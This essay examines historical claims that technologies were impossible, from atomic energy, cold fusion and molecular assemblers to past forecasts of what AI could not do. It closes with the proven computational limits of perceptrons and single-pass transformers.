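In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the next day's *Times*, which reported him as saying that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". People usually quote that remark alone, but just before it Rutherford had said, about protons striking atoms, that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". A cabled version dropped the qualification almost at once. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved it was moonshine to hope that splitting the atom "would release the mighty energy of Nature".

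Rutherford was right about proton beams. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, roughly seventy times the energy of a proton accelerated through 250,000 volts. But only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, so the beam used more than ten million times as much energy as the splits released.

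The report annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, who soon thought of a way round the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 steps, a single neutron would have caused about a million billion billion splits. Nobody would have to supply energy for each split, so the poor efficiency of the beam would no longer matter.

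Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He tried a few without success, and on 21 December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. That same week the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the results that revealed the fission of uranium. The first reactor ran four years later. So the inventor of the chain reaction had also drawn too strong a conclusion from testing only a few elements.

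Rutherford may not have believed his famous failed prediction about nuclear energy. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might release this energy and played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as fearing that the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace.

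### Perpetual motion and cold fusion

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining machines announced as perpetual motion. In its published explanation, the Academy called building one "absolutely impossible". The academicians reasoned that even without friction, a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. They also had long experience of failed machines, and noted that the pursuit had ruined families. Physicists did not state the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s, but every test since then has supported the Academy.

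Conservation of energy applies to every design, so a patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in it. US examiners don't ordinarily ask for a working model, but they make an exception for perpetual motion. When the inventor Joseph Newman went to court over a machine that supposedly produced more energy than it consumed, the National Bureau of Standards tested it in 1986 and found that it produced less.

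The law of conservation of energy forbids a machine that creates energy, but not one that runs for a very long time on a source nobody has recognised. In 1903 radium was known to give off heat with no visible fuel, and Newcomb wrote that it seemed to embody "perpetual motion itself, almost". The energy came from the nuclei of its atoms, so the law held, but anyone who had dismissed the heat as impossible would have been wrong.

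In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and obtained more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the extra heat to an unrecognised source, the "cold fusion" of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. This would not violate conservation of energy, but deuterium nuclei repel one another so strongly that measurable fusion normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Known fusion reactions would also have produced far more neutrons than anyone detected.

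A government panel's final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), found that the reported results "do not present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy will result" (quoted in Messinger, Metzler and Price, *Gatekeeping*, 2026). It called room-temperature fusion "contrary to all understanding gained of nuclear reactions in the last half century". But it also stated that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved, which is more careful than the debunking people often attribute to the panel. The co-chair, Norman Ramsey, had secured that caveat by threatening to resign. The panel opposed special funding and research centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments.

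Messinger and colleagues, who favour cold fusion research and two of whom work in it, argue that the scientific community judged the field too quickly. Most of the "failed replications" were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their work. The pair reportedly found heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, while a well-known failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested just one. At those rates, a laboratory that copied the method perfectly would need 14 to 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. This is a good objection to the early negative experiments, but it does not address the theoretical case against cold fusion.

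A much better search began in 2015. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), Google spent $10 million on a team of about 30 people, who worked without publicity so as to avoid distraction. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, published the results in *Nature*. They had investigated three of the field's most prominent claims:

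- **Palladium packed with hydrogen.** Supporters said that excess heat appeared only above about 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. Palladium normally holds about 0.7, and the team almost never managed to exceed the threshold.
- **Hot metal powders.** The team heated nickel powder with a hydrogen-rich compound in purpose-built calorimeters, which measure heat. They designed the tests to have a 98% chance of detecting about 10% excess heat. In 16 months, none of 420 samples produced any evidence of it.
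- **Pulses of charged gas.** They fired deuterium ions at palladium wires for up to weeks at a time and looked for extra tritium, a product of fusion. They found none.

The programme found no evidence of cold fusion, but its three negative results are not equally informative. The powder tests are strong evidence against 10% excess heat under the conditions tried, because the team had calculated how likely they were to detect it. The palladium work provides little evidence about whether heat appears above the threshold, because the team rarely reached it. Berlinguette and colleagues therefore considered continued scepticism justified, but wanted more work before anyone ruled out cold fusion entirely.

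Interest in cold fusion has continued since then. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported that a US government agency was giving another $10 million to eight projects. In 2025 Berlinguette's laboratory showed that electrochemistry could raise the rate of ordinary fusion in a palladium target under an ion beam. Nature Asia gives the increase as 15%, with an output of about a billionth of a watt for an input of 15 watts. The result is interesting, but it isn't the effect announced in 1989. After 37 years nobody has a widely accepted experiment that produces cold fusion on demand, so its dismissal as an energy source has held.

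Messinger and colleagues also argue that the panel and *Nature* ignored the consequences of a mistake. With a possible source of clean, cheap energy at stake, they say, the panel should have asked for convincing evidence that there was nothing to find. This applies Rudner's point about lethal drugs to a lost benefit, and it is a fair reason to pay for a few careful experiments. But the probability of success has to count too. Otherwise the same argument would keep every such question open, including whether a perpetual motion machine is possible, since that would be worth even more.

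### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular-scale machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." Smalley championed nanotechnology and was rejecting only this kind of machine.

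Smalley gave two reasons. During a chemical reaction, each atom responds to all its neighbours, so controlling the reaction would take many tiny manipulator arms. These would not fit because they are made of atoms themselves, which he called the problem of fat fingers. He also described a problem of sticky fingers, in which an atom would often bond to the arm and not come off.

Drexler answered in an open letter, and in 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between him and Smalley. Drexler said that his proposal had never included such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where nobody could make steel or a silicon crystal, and asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler said that machinery would press reactive molecules together in a controlled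 position, and cited his 1992 technical book. Smalley accused him of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want".

Drexler wanted a physical argument that ruled out the designs he had proposed, while Smalley wanted a specific reaction and tool that would work. Both requests were reasonable. Someone who says "not possible" needs an argument that covers the alternatives, and Smalley's covered mainly one way of building an assembler. But failing to refute a design doesn't show that it works, and ribosomes are poor evidence for machines that build with diamond or metal.

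In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council took neither side. It judged that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, including their speed and error rates, and recommended experiments to test the theory. Chemists have since made molecular machines that join a few building blocks in a set order, but nobody has built Drexler's assembler.

### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

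In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke attributed bad predictions of this kind to failures of nerve and failures of imagination. A failure of nerve happens when people have the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. A failure of imagination happens when people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered. Clarke put Newcomb in the first group and Rutherford in the second.

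Newcomb fits well, because everything he needed was known and some of it was in his own chapter. He did not lack imagination, since he wrote at length about controlling gravity and the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. He expected human flight to depend on a discovery of that sort, but a better engine and better wings were enough. Rutherford fits less well. Fission had not been discovered in 1933, but the neutron had, and as reported in the *Times*, he qualified his remark by referring to "these processes".

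The dismissals that held up are a harder test of Clarke's idea. In 1989 the panel wrote that cold fusion would require "an entirely new nuclear process". If someone had found one, that sentence would now look like a failure of imagination. The Academy's resolution would look even worse if somebody had built a perpetual motion machine. Smalley's article could still prove right or wrong. A critic can always say that undiscovered facts might exist, so the charge of failed imagination doesn't distinguish good dismissals from bad ones until the outcome is known.

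Failure of nerve is easier to check in advance. A reader in 1903 could have let the speed vary in Newcomb's scaling law and looked up the weight of a petrol engine. Confidence in a dismissal should also rise with how much would have to be discovered for it to be wrong. In roughly increasing order, flight needed no new physics, atomic energy needed a new reaction compatible with known laws, cold fusion needs an unknown process that speeds up fusion enormously and hides the usual radiation, and perpetual motion would mean giving up conservation of energy.

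### Why famous errors give no error rate

Clarke is better known for a law he drew from such cases, which is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". That is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, and a collection of famous errors can't support it.

Suppose experts have made 1,000 dismissals, 20 of them wrong, and an author compiles a book of 15 wrong ones and one right one. About 94% of the dismissals in the book are mistakes, but the true rate is 2%. The author could have compiled the same book if experts had made only 40 dismissals and been wrong in half of them. Readers can't tell these cases apart because the book doesn't give the total number of dismissals that were right.

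Newcomb's own writing also contains dismissals that have held up. His 1901 article recalls that Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and that people ridiculed the scientists who correctly called the idea absurd. In the chapter on flying machines, he dismissed a balloon designed to float by having the air pumped out of it, because no known material could be both light enough and strong enough. Nobody has flown a passenger in one. These dismissals appear within a few pages of his famous mistake, but hardly anyone quotes them.

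Estimating how often such dismissals are wrong would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome. Researchers could collect every claim that a technology was impossible from, say, fifty years of one scientific journal. They would record what each claim covered, how confident its author was and what evidence it cited, preferably before looking up the outcome. Unresolved cases, like Smalley's, and possibly insincere remarks, like Rutherford's, would each need their own category. Even then, there would probably be no single error rate, because a dismissal based on a conservation law has little in common with one based on a few failed experiments.

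The existing studies closest to this question sampled forecasts that something would happen, rather than dismissals. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (George Wise, 1976) checked more than 1,500 predictions that Americans published in those years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it, and experts did only slightly better than other people. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) used a panel to judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true on time, but fewer than half in other fields had.

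Those results indicate that someone who had denied every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right more often than not outside computing and communications, but wrong about four times in five within them. A denial counts as right if the innovation hadn't arrived by 2000, even if it arrived in 2005, so the figures can't show how often "never" is right. They do suggest that sceptics' record varies greatly between fields and has been especially bad in computing, where dismissals have a long history.

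## Why did many claims about what computers cannot do turn out wrong?

Critics of computers have often named a particular task that machines would not do, which makes their claims easy to check later. The five claims below were made between 1960 and 2022. In each case the critic had seen the systems of the time fail and offered an explanation. Most of the explanations were at least partly right, but the claims went well beyond what they supported.

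### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

During the 1950s, many researchers expected that computers would soon translate scientific papers without human help. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) called this "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future".

Bar-Hillel's example is a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader of English knows that this pen is a playpen, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work that out.

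Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A program can't reliably replace this knowledge by looking at nearby words. If it takes "pen" to be a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is close by, it will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly. Colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge, but Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". The facts people know can't all be listed, since someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

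Bar-Hillel's claim varied in scope. He used the phrases "the foreseeable future" and "no imaginable program" within a page of each other, though the first makes the claim much weaker than the second does. In a later article, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that even for technical texts, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

Language models now interpret the sentence correctly, though nobody wrote an encyclopedia for them. They learned the relative sizes of boxes and pens, and much else, by learning to predict words in enormous amounts of text. This statistical approach succeeded even though Bar-Hillel's longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising the "overestimation" of statistics.

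He was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, a point many of his colleagues had overlooked, and that no program of the time had that knowledge. His forecast about the foreseeable future held for decades. He also recommended that machines produce drafts for people to correct, and translators still work that way when a mistake would be serious.

### Dreyfus and the chess machines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), compared that forecast with the results so far. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon and his colleagues' chess program in 35 moves. With two years left before the deadline, Dreyfus concluded that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

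Dreyfus explained the failure by describing how people play chess. A good player does not examine most of the possible moves. Something about the position draws the player's attention to one part of the board, helped by a vague awareness of the rest, which Dreyfus called fringe consciousness. Only then does the player start "counting out" moves and replies. In Dreyfus's account, a computer could only count out, and the possibilities multiply too fast. Programmers tried to reduce them with rules of thumb, such as avoiding danger. But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and some of those judgements depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that programmers who kept refining the definition would end up in a circle, and that the limits of such programs would become "a matter of principle". He thought major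 progress in areas like this would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. People have since exaggerated what he had predicted. In his 1965 paper, he reported that a child had beaten one program, and said it was unclear what a program would need to play even mediocre chess. *MacHack Attack* claims he had asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, and the anthropology blog CASTAC gives a similar version, but the 1965 paper contains no such prediction.

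The 1967 game between Hubert Dreyfus and Mac Hack VI showed that Dreyfus's account of the state of the art was out of date. It may already have been out of date when he wrote it, since the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* says that an earlier MIT program could beat amateurs by 1962. But the result is weak evidence about whether chess programs had a limit in principle, because Dreyfus played badly. The chess coach who annotated the game in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) calls him a beginner.

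The better refutation came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Counting out possible moves was enough to win, given fast enough hardware and a well-tuned way of scoring positions.

Simon's forecast was still wrong by thirty years. David Levy, a chess master and a more careful sceptic, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in the next ten years, and won, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1984, a panel of experts still could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player.

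Dreyfus was right that Simon was too optimistic, and probably right that people find good moves by noticing where to look. He also suggested that a player who could ask a machine to count out moves "would be a formidable opponent", and teams of people and computers later proved him right.

### Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion

In 1973, the problem of multiplying possibilities, known as the combinatorial explosion, became part of a debate over public funding for AI research. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university science, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill whether AI research deserved support. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. McCarthy noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the report referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

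According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill argued that general-purpose methods worked on small problems but soon took impractically long on bigger ones, unless researchers added detailed knowledge of each problem. He judged chess programs no better than human amateurs, and found attempts to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing. He expected industrial automation and computer models of the brain to survive as parts of other fields. He thought that within 25 years researchers would abandon the work in between, which aimed at general intelligence.

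The number of possible move sequences in chess does grow exponentially with each move a program looks ahead. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead ten moves, five by each side, means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly three million billion. At Deep Blue's speed that would take about 160 days. But a program can skip any line that one player would never allow because that player already has a better option. In the best case this leaves only about 100 million positions, which would take half a second. Looking two moves further ahead still multiplies the work by 35, but the growth becomes a problem only at much greater depths.

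Deep Blue won 24 years after the report, although its programmers had given it a lot of specific chess knowledge, as Lighthill said they would have to. DeepMind's AlphaZero provided a stronger counterexample in 2017. It used the same learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules and practising against itself. It beat the strongest conventional chess program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, because it had learned which moves were worth considering. This also supports Dreyfus's idea that strong players need a sense of where to look, but AlphaZero ran on digital computers.

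Lighthill was right that blind search doesn't scale and that the general methods of 1973 were weak, but he wrongly expected that nobody would find better ones. His pessimism about robots has stayed justified for longer, since machines have learned to handle everyday objects much more slowly than they learned to play chess or write.

### LeCun's moving table

In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no question that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain. His negative claim was about machines trained only on text.

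LeCun gave the example of an object resting on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text anywhere explains this, so he said a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

He offered an argument but no test, and within about a year chatbots trained almost entirely on text were answering the question correctly. The weak step in his argument was the assumption that a model can learn a fact only if somebody has written it down. People write about waiters carrying glasses on trays, plates sliding off tables on ships and luggage travelling on carts. A model that learns to predict such sentences can learn a pattern that also applies to the table. Bar-Hillel's point about the eight chairs applies here, since people don't store most of what they know as separate facts and a model doesn't have to either.

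A similar prediction stayed correct for a little longer. *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer To Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* reports that LeCun held a sheet of paper in both hands and said ChatGPT would not correctly predict what happened if he let go with one. According to the 2023 article, ChatGPT answered that the sheet would move towards the hand that had let go, but it actually moved towards the hand still holding it. If LeCun had used this example in 2022, he would have looked right for a while, although the argument behind it would have been just as weak.

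LeCun's broader case for learning from observation is still reasonable. In another interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model. That difference may explain why children learn to handle objects so well, but it does not show that a particular fact about physics is missing from text.

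### Alexander's bet on image models

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw everything in a request but often combined the parts wrongly. For "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which roughly means building a whole correctly from its parts. The blogger Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix the problem. He bet $100 with a reader called Vitor, who had replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

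The terms were unusually clear. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each of five prompts, including the astronaut prompt and one for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander said he had won the bet in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried Google's Imagen, using robots because it would not generate people, and counted three successes: a cat in a top hat, the llama, and a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral. The data-labelling company Surge AI then showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat, but only five accepted the best llama, whose bell looked more like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and Alexander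 withdrew his claim.

Other optimists also expected success too soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows forecasters giving about a 90% chance of a win by the end of 2023. When Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, the model passed on only two of the five prompts. At the end of 2024, a user's *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave images from the same model three. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that the bet ended when GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

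An unreliable model could have won the bet. If each image independently had a 10% chance of being right, a model would have a 65% chance of passing each prompt and a 77% chance of winning. GPT-4o did much better than that.

### Four mistakes behind the claims

**Some claims treated the failure of one method as the failure of all.** In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT researcher Seymour Papert's main complaint was that Dreyfus took technical problems that Simon's team had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. Dreyfus also ignored the size of computers. Papert wrote that even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1960s, one could still ask whether a machine with a million times the capacity could do it. Bar-Hillel made the same mistake when he considered only an encyclopedia that people would have to supply,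 and Lighthill made it about general methods.

Some claims turned out wrong because they treated one example as a whole ability. LeCun used the table to illustrate a claim about physical common sense in general. But a model can fail such an example for reasons unrelated to the wider ability, and can learn it without gaining the rest. Optimists make the same mistake in reverse. In his early announcement, Alexander treated a few approximately correct pictures as evidence that progress had largely dealt with composition, although he did not claim full mastery.

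Some people said "never" when their evidence supported only "not yet". Bar-Hillel's points about dictionaries and nearby words did not support his claim that no imaginable program would work. He could have defended for decades the narrower claim that no method then known would work. Levy bet only that no computer would beat him by a set date, so he could be right even though a computer later became champion.

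Optimists made the corresponding mistake, often saying "soon" when the evidence supported only "possible". Dreyfus quotes a researcher who wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen. Another researcher promised in 1957 that a device able to read a whole printed page at a glance would exist in about two years. Bar-Hillel cited that forecast as an example of excessive optimism and passed on a more cautious estimate of five years, which also proved too short. He had a good explanation for these failures, which he called the "80% fallacy". Researchers solve most of a problem quickly and assume the rest will take only a little more effort, when they have solved the easy part.

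**Redefining the task after a machine has done it.** By 1992, Dreyfus's target in *What Computers Still Can't Do* was "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the programme of building intelligence out of facts and rules. He acknowledged that nobody had proved even this impossible, but saw no reason to think it could ever succeed. He welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples instead. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that he said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over". He had a strong case about facts and rules. But in 1965 he had also said that progress would require a different sort of machine from the digital computer, and neural networks run on digital computers. His narrower claim survived partly because he had dropped this earlier one, which was wrong.

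### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

Supporters of AI often complain that critics name a test of real intelligence and abandon it when a machine passes. Alexander argues that whenever people have said an AI could never do something without "real understanding", better pattern-matching has eventually done it. Critics reply that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

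Critics are sometimes right to drop a test after a computer passes it. In 1989 Kasparov said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible. Deep Blue beat him eight years later and could do neither. The supposed connection between chess and other abilities proved false, so people had good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. But anyone who had said that a computer could not play championship chess was still wrong, even though the machine doesn't play as people do. Papert had already pointed out that we cannot infer from how thinking feels to us how a machine must get the same result.

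The dispute over images is more evenly balanced. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Marcus had not changed his standard, since he had never accepted the bet as a good test and had already argued in 2022 that the general phenomenon mattered more than the particular prompts.

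Training on the published prompts can't be the whole explanation, though. Marcus also found that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, and that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Alexander admitted that GPT-4o failed when he combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, a raven and a key. GPT-4o could probably combine a handful of things, even in unfamiliar scenes, but made mistakes when there were more of them or when the parts were very odd. Asking whether it had "mastered" compositionality hides most of that detail. Papert had made the same objection to asking "can computers play chess, yes or no?" when some computers could play to some degree.

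Marcus ended with a new forecast, that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. This was a fair way to revise a claim after losing a test, because he conceded what the machine did, said what he still expected it to get wrong, and set a date. The models have improved since. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle chased by a police car. One good picture doesn't refute Marcus, who predicted only that failures would be easy to find, so testing his forecast requires looking for them.

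## Can a mathematical proof rule out a capability?

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Lighthill saw particular programs fail and concluded that all programs would. A mathematical proof can justify a conclusion that broad, because it covers every machine that meets its assumptions, including machines nobody has built. It doesn't cover any others, so anyone who uses a theorem to rule out a capability also has to show that the assumptions describe the system in question and the way people use it.

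### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to classify patterns from examples. A perceptron makes its decision with a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The machine learns by adjusting its weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that these machines have limits that no amount of learning can remove.

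The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, a single unit would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first condition requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training method can find any that do.

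Adding two units, called a hidden layer, between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. The first hidden unit outputs 1 when the inputs add up to more than 0.5, meaning that at least one of them is 1. The second outputs 1 when they add up to more than 1.5, meaning that both are 1. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is more than 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1. The proof is still correct because it covers only a single unit, and this network has three.

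Minsky and Papert's own theorems went further, covering perceptrons with a first layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some or all of an image's points. A single threshold unit then took a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. They proved that such a machine can't determine whether an image has an odd number of black dots (exclusive-or for many inputs) unless at least one detector is connected to the whole image. They also proved that if each detector is connected to only a limited number of points, the machine can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece once the image is large enough.

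Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorems about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered a conjecture, "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgement. The conjecture was reasonable in 1969, when nobody had a good way to train hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which does train them, and today's language models are multilayer networks that learn this way.

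A common story is that the book brought on an "AI winter" of about fifteen years, and Triple Ampersand (2020) traces this story through later commentary on AI. According to a 1996 article by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, the official version of the controversy was that Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version took hold because symbolic AI, the rival rule-based approach that Dreyfus criticised, was establishing itself as an institution and seeking legitimacy. Researchers in the field interpreted the results in various ways, and people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

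Money also mattered, and according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes an official of the US Office of Naval Research on how far the defence agency ARPA's spending on symbolic AI exceeded the Navy's support for Rosenblatt. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, Papert complained that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story" with fairytale overtones. The book was probably one influence among several. Its theorems could not have justified giving up on multilayer networks, and anyone who thought they did had confused the theorems with the conjecture.

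### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have many layers, so the exclusive-or proof doesn't apply to them. But they are limited in another way, because they send the text so far through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or part of a word. A model with 100 layers uses 100 whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

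In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one such pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits of threshold units, much like Minsky and Papert's, can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of units may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program with very little memory must also be able to write out the circuits. The theorem assumes "log precision", meaning that each number inside the model has a digit count proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

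The limit comes from a design choice. With enough processors, a computer can solve any TC⁰ problem in constant time. Engineers wanted that kind of parallelism because it makes training on enormous amounts of text practical. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore expect similar limits on any architecture that people can train at massive scale.

One certain consequence is that a single pass of a transformer can't work out who is winning from every position in the board game Hex, on boards of every size. A computer with very little memory could simulate the whole pass, and mathematicians have proved that such a computer can't solve this problem.

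Other consequences depend on an unproved assumption. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a long list of rearrangements, each of which may move any of the cups. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains all of TC⁰ and may be larger. If NC¹ is larger, no transformer can solve the cup problem in a single pass for lists of every length. If the classes are equal, TC⁰ circuits can solve it, and the theorem gives no reason to think that transformers can't.

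The theorem is about handling lists "of every length", so it is compatible with a transformer that never makes a mistake on lists of up to 1,000 rearrangements. A large enough circuit could store every answer for those lists. If a model loses track after thirty moves, the theorem doesn't prove that thirty is the limit.

The gap is larger when the model is allowed to write things down. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every word and can read what it has already written. In the cup problem, it can write the current order after each rearrangement, so each pass only has to apply one rearrangement to the latest order, which is easy. A longer list leads to more passes, so the amount of step-by-step computation grows with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that idealised transformers that can write a polynomial number of steps (one that grows as a fixed power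 of the input's length) can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the transformers gain much less.

The claim that transformers can't track the cups is therefore true, at best, only of a transformer that has to answer immediately. People mostly don't use these models that way, and a model that can run code could solve the problem with a short program.

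### Which assumptions are still unproved?

TC⁰ and NC¹ could still be equal. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved them different, despite major advances this autumn in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of theoretical results that an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, contains no such proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the 1970s. This result means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, in a polynomial number of steps.

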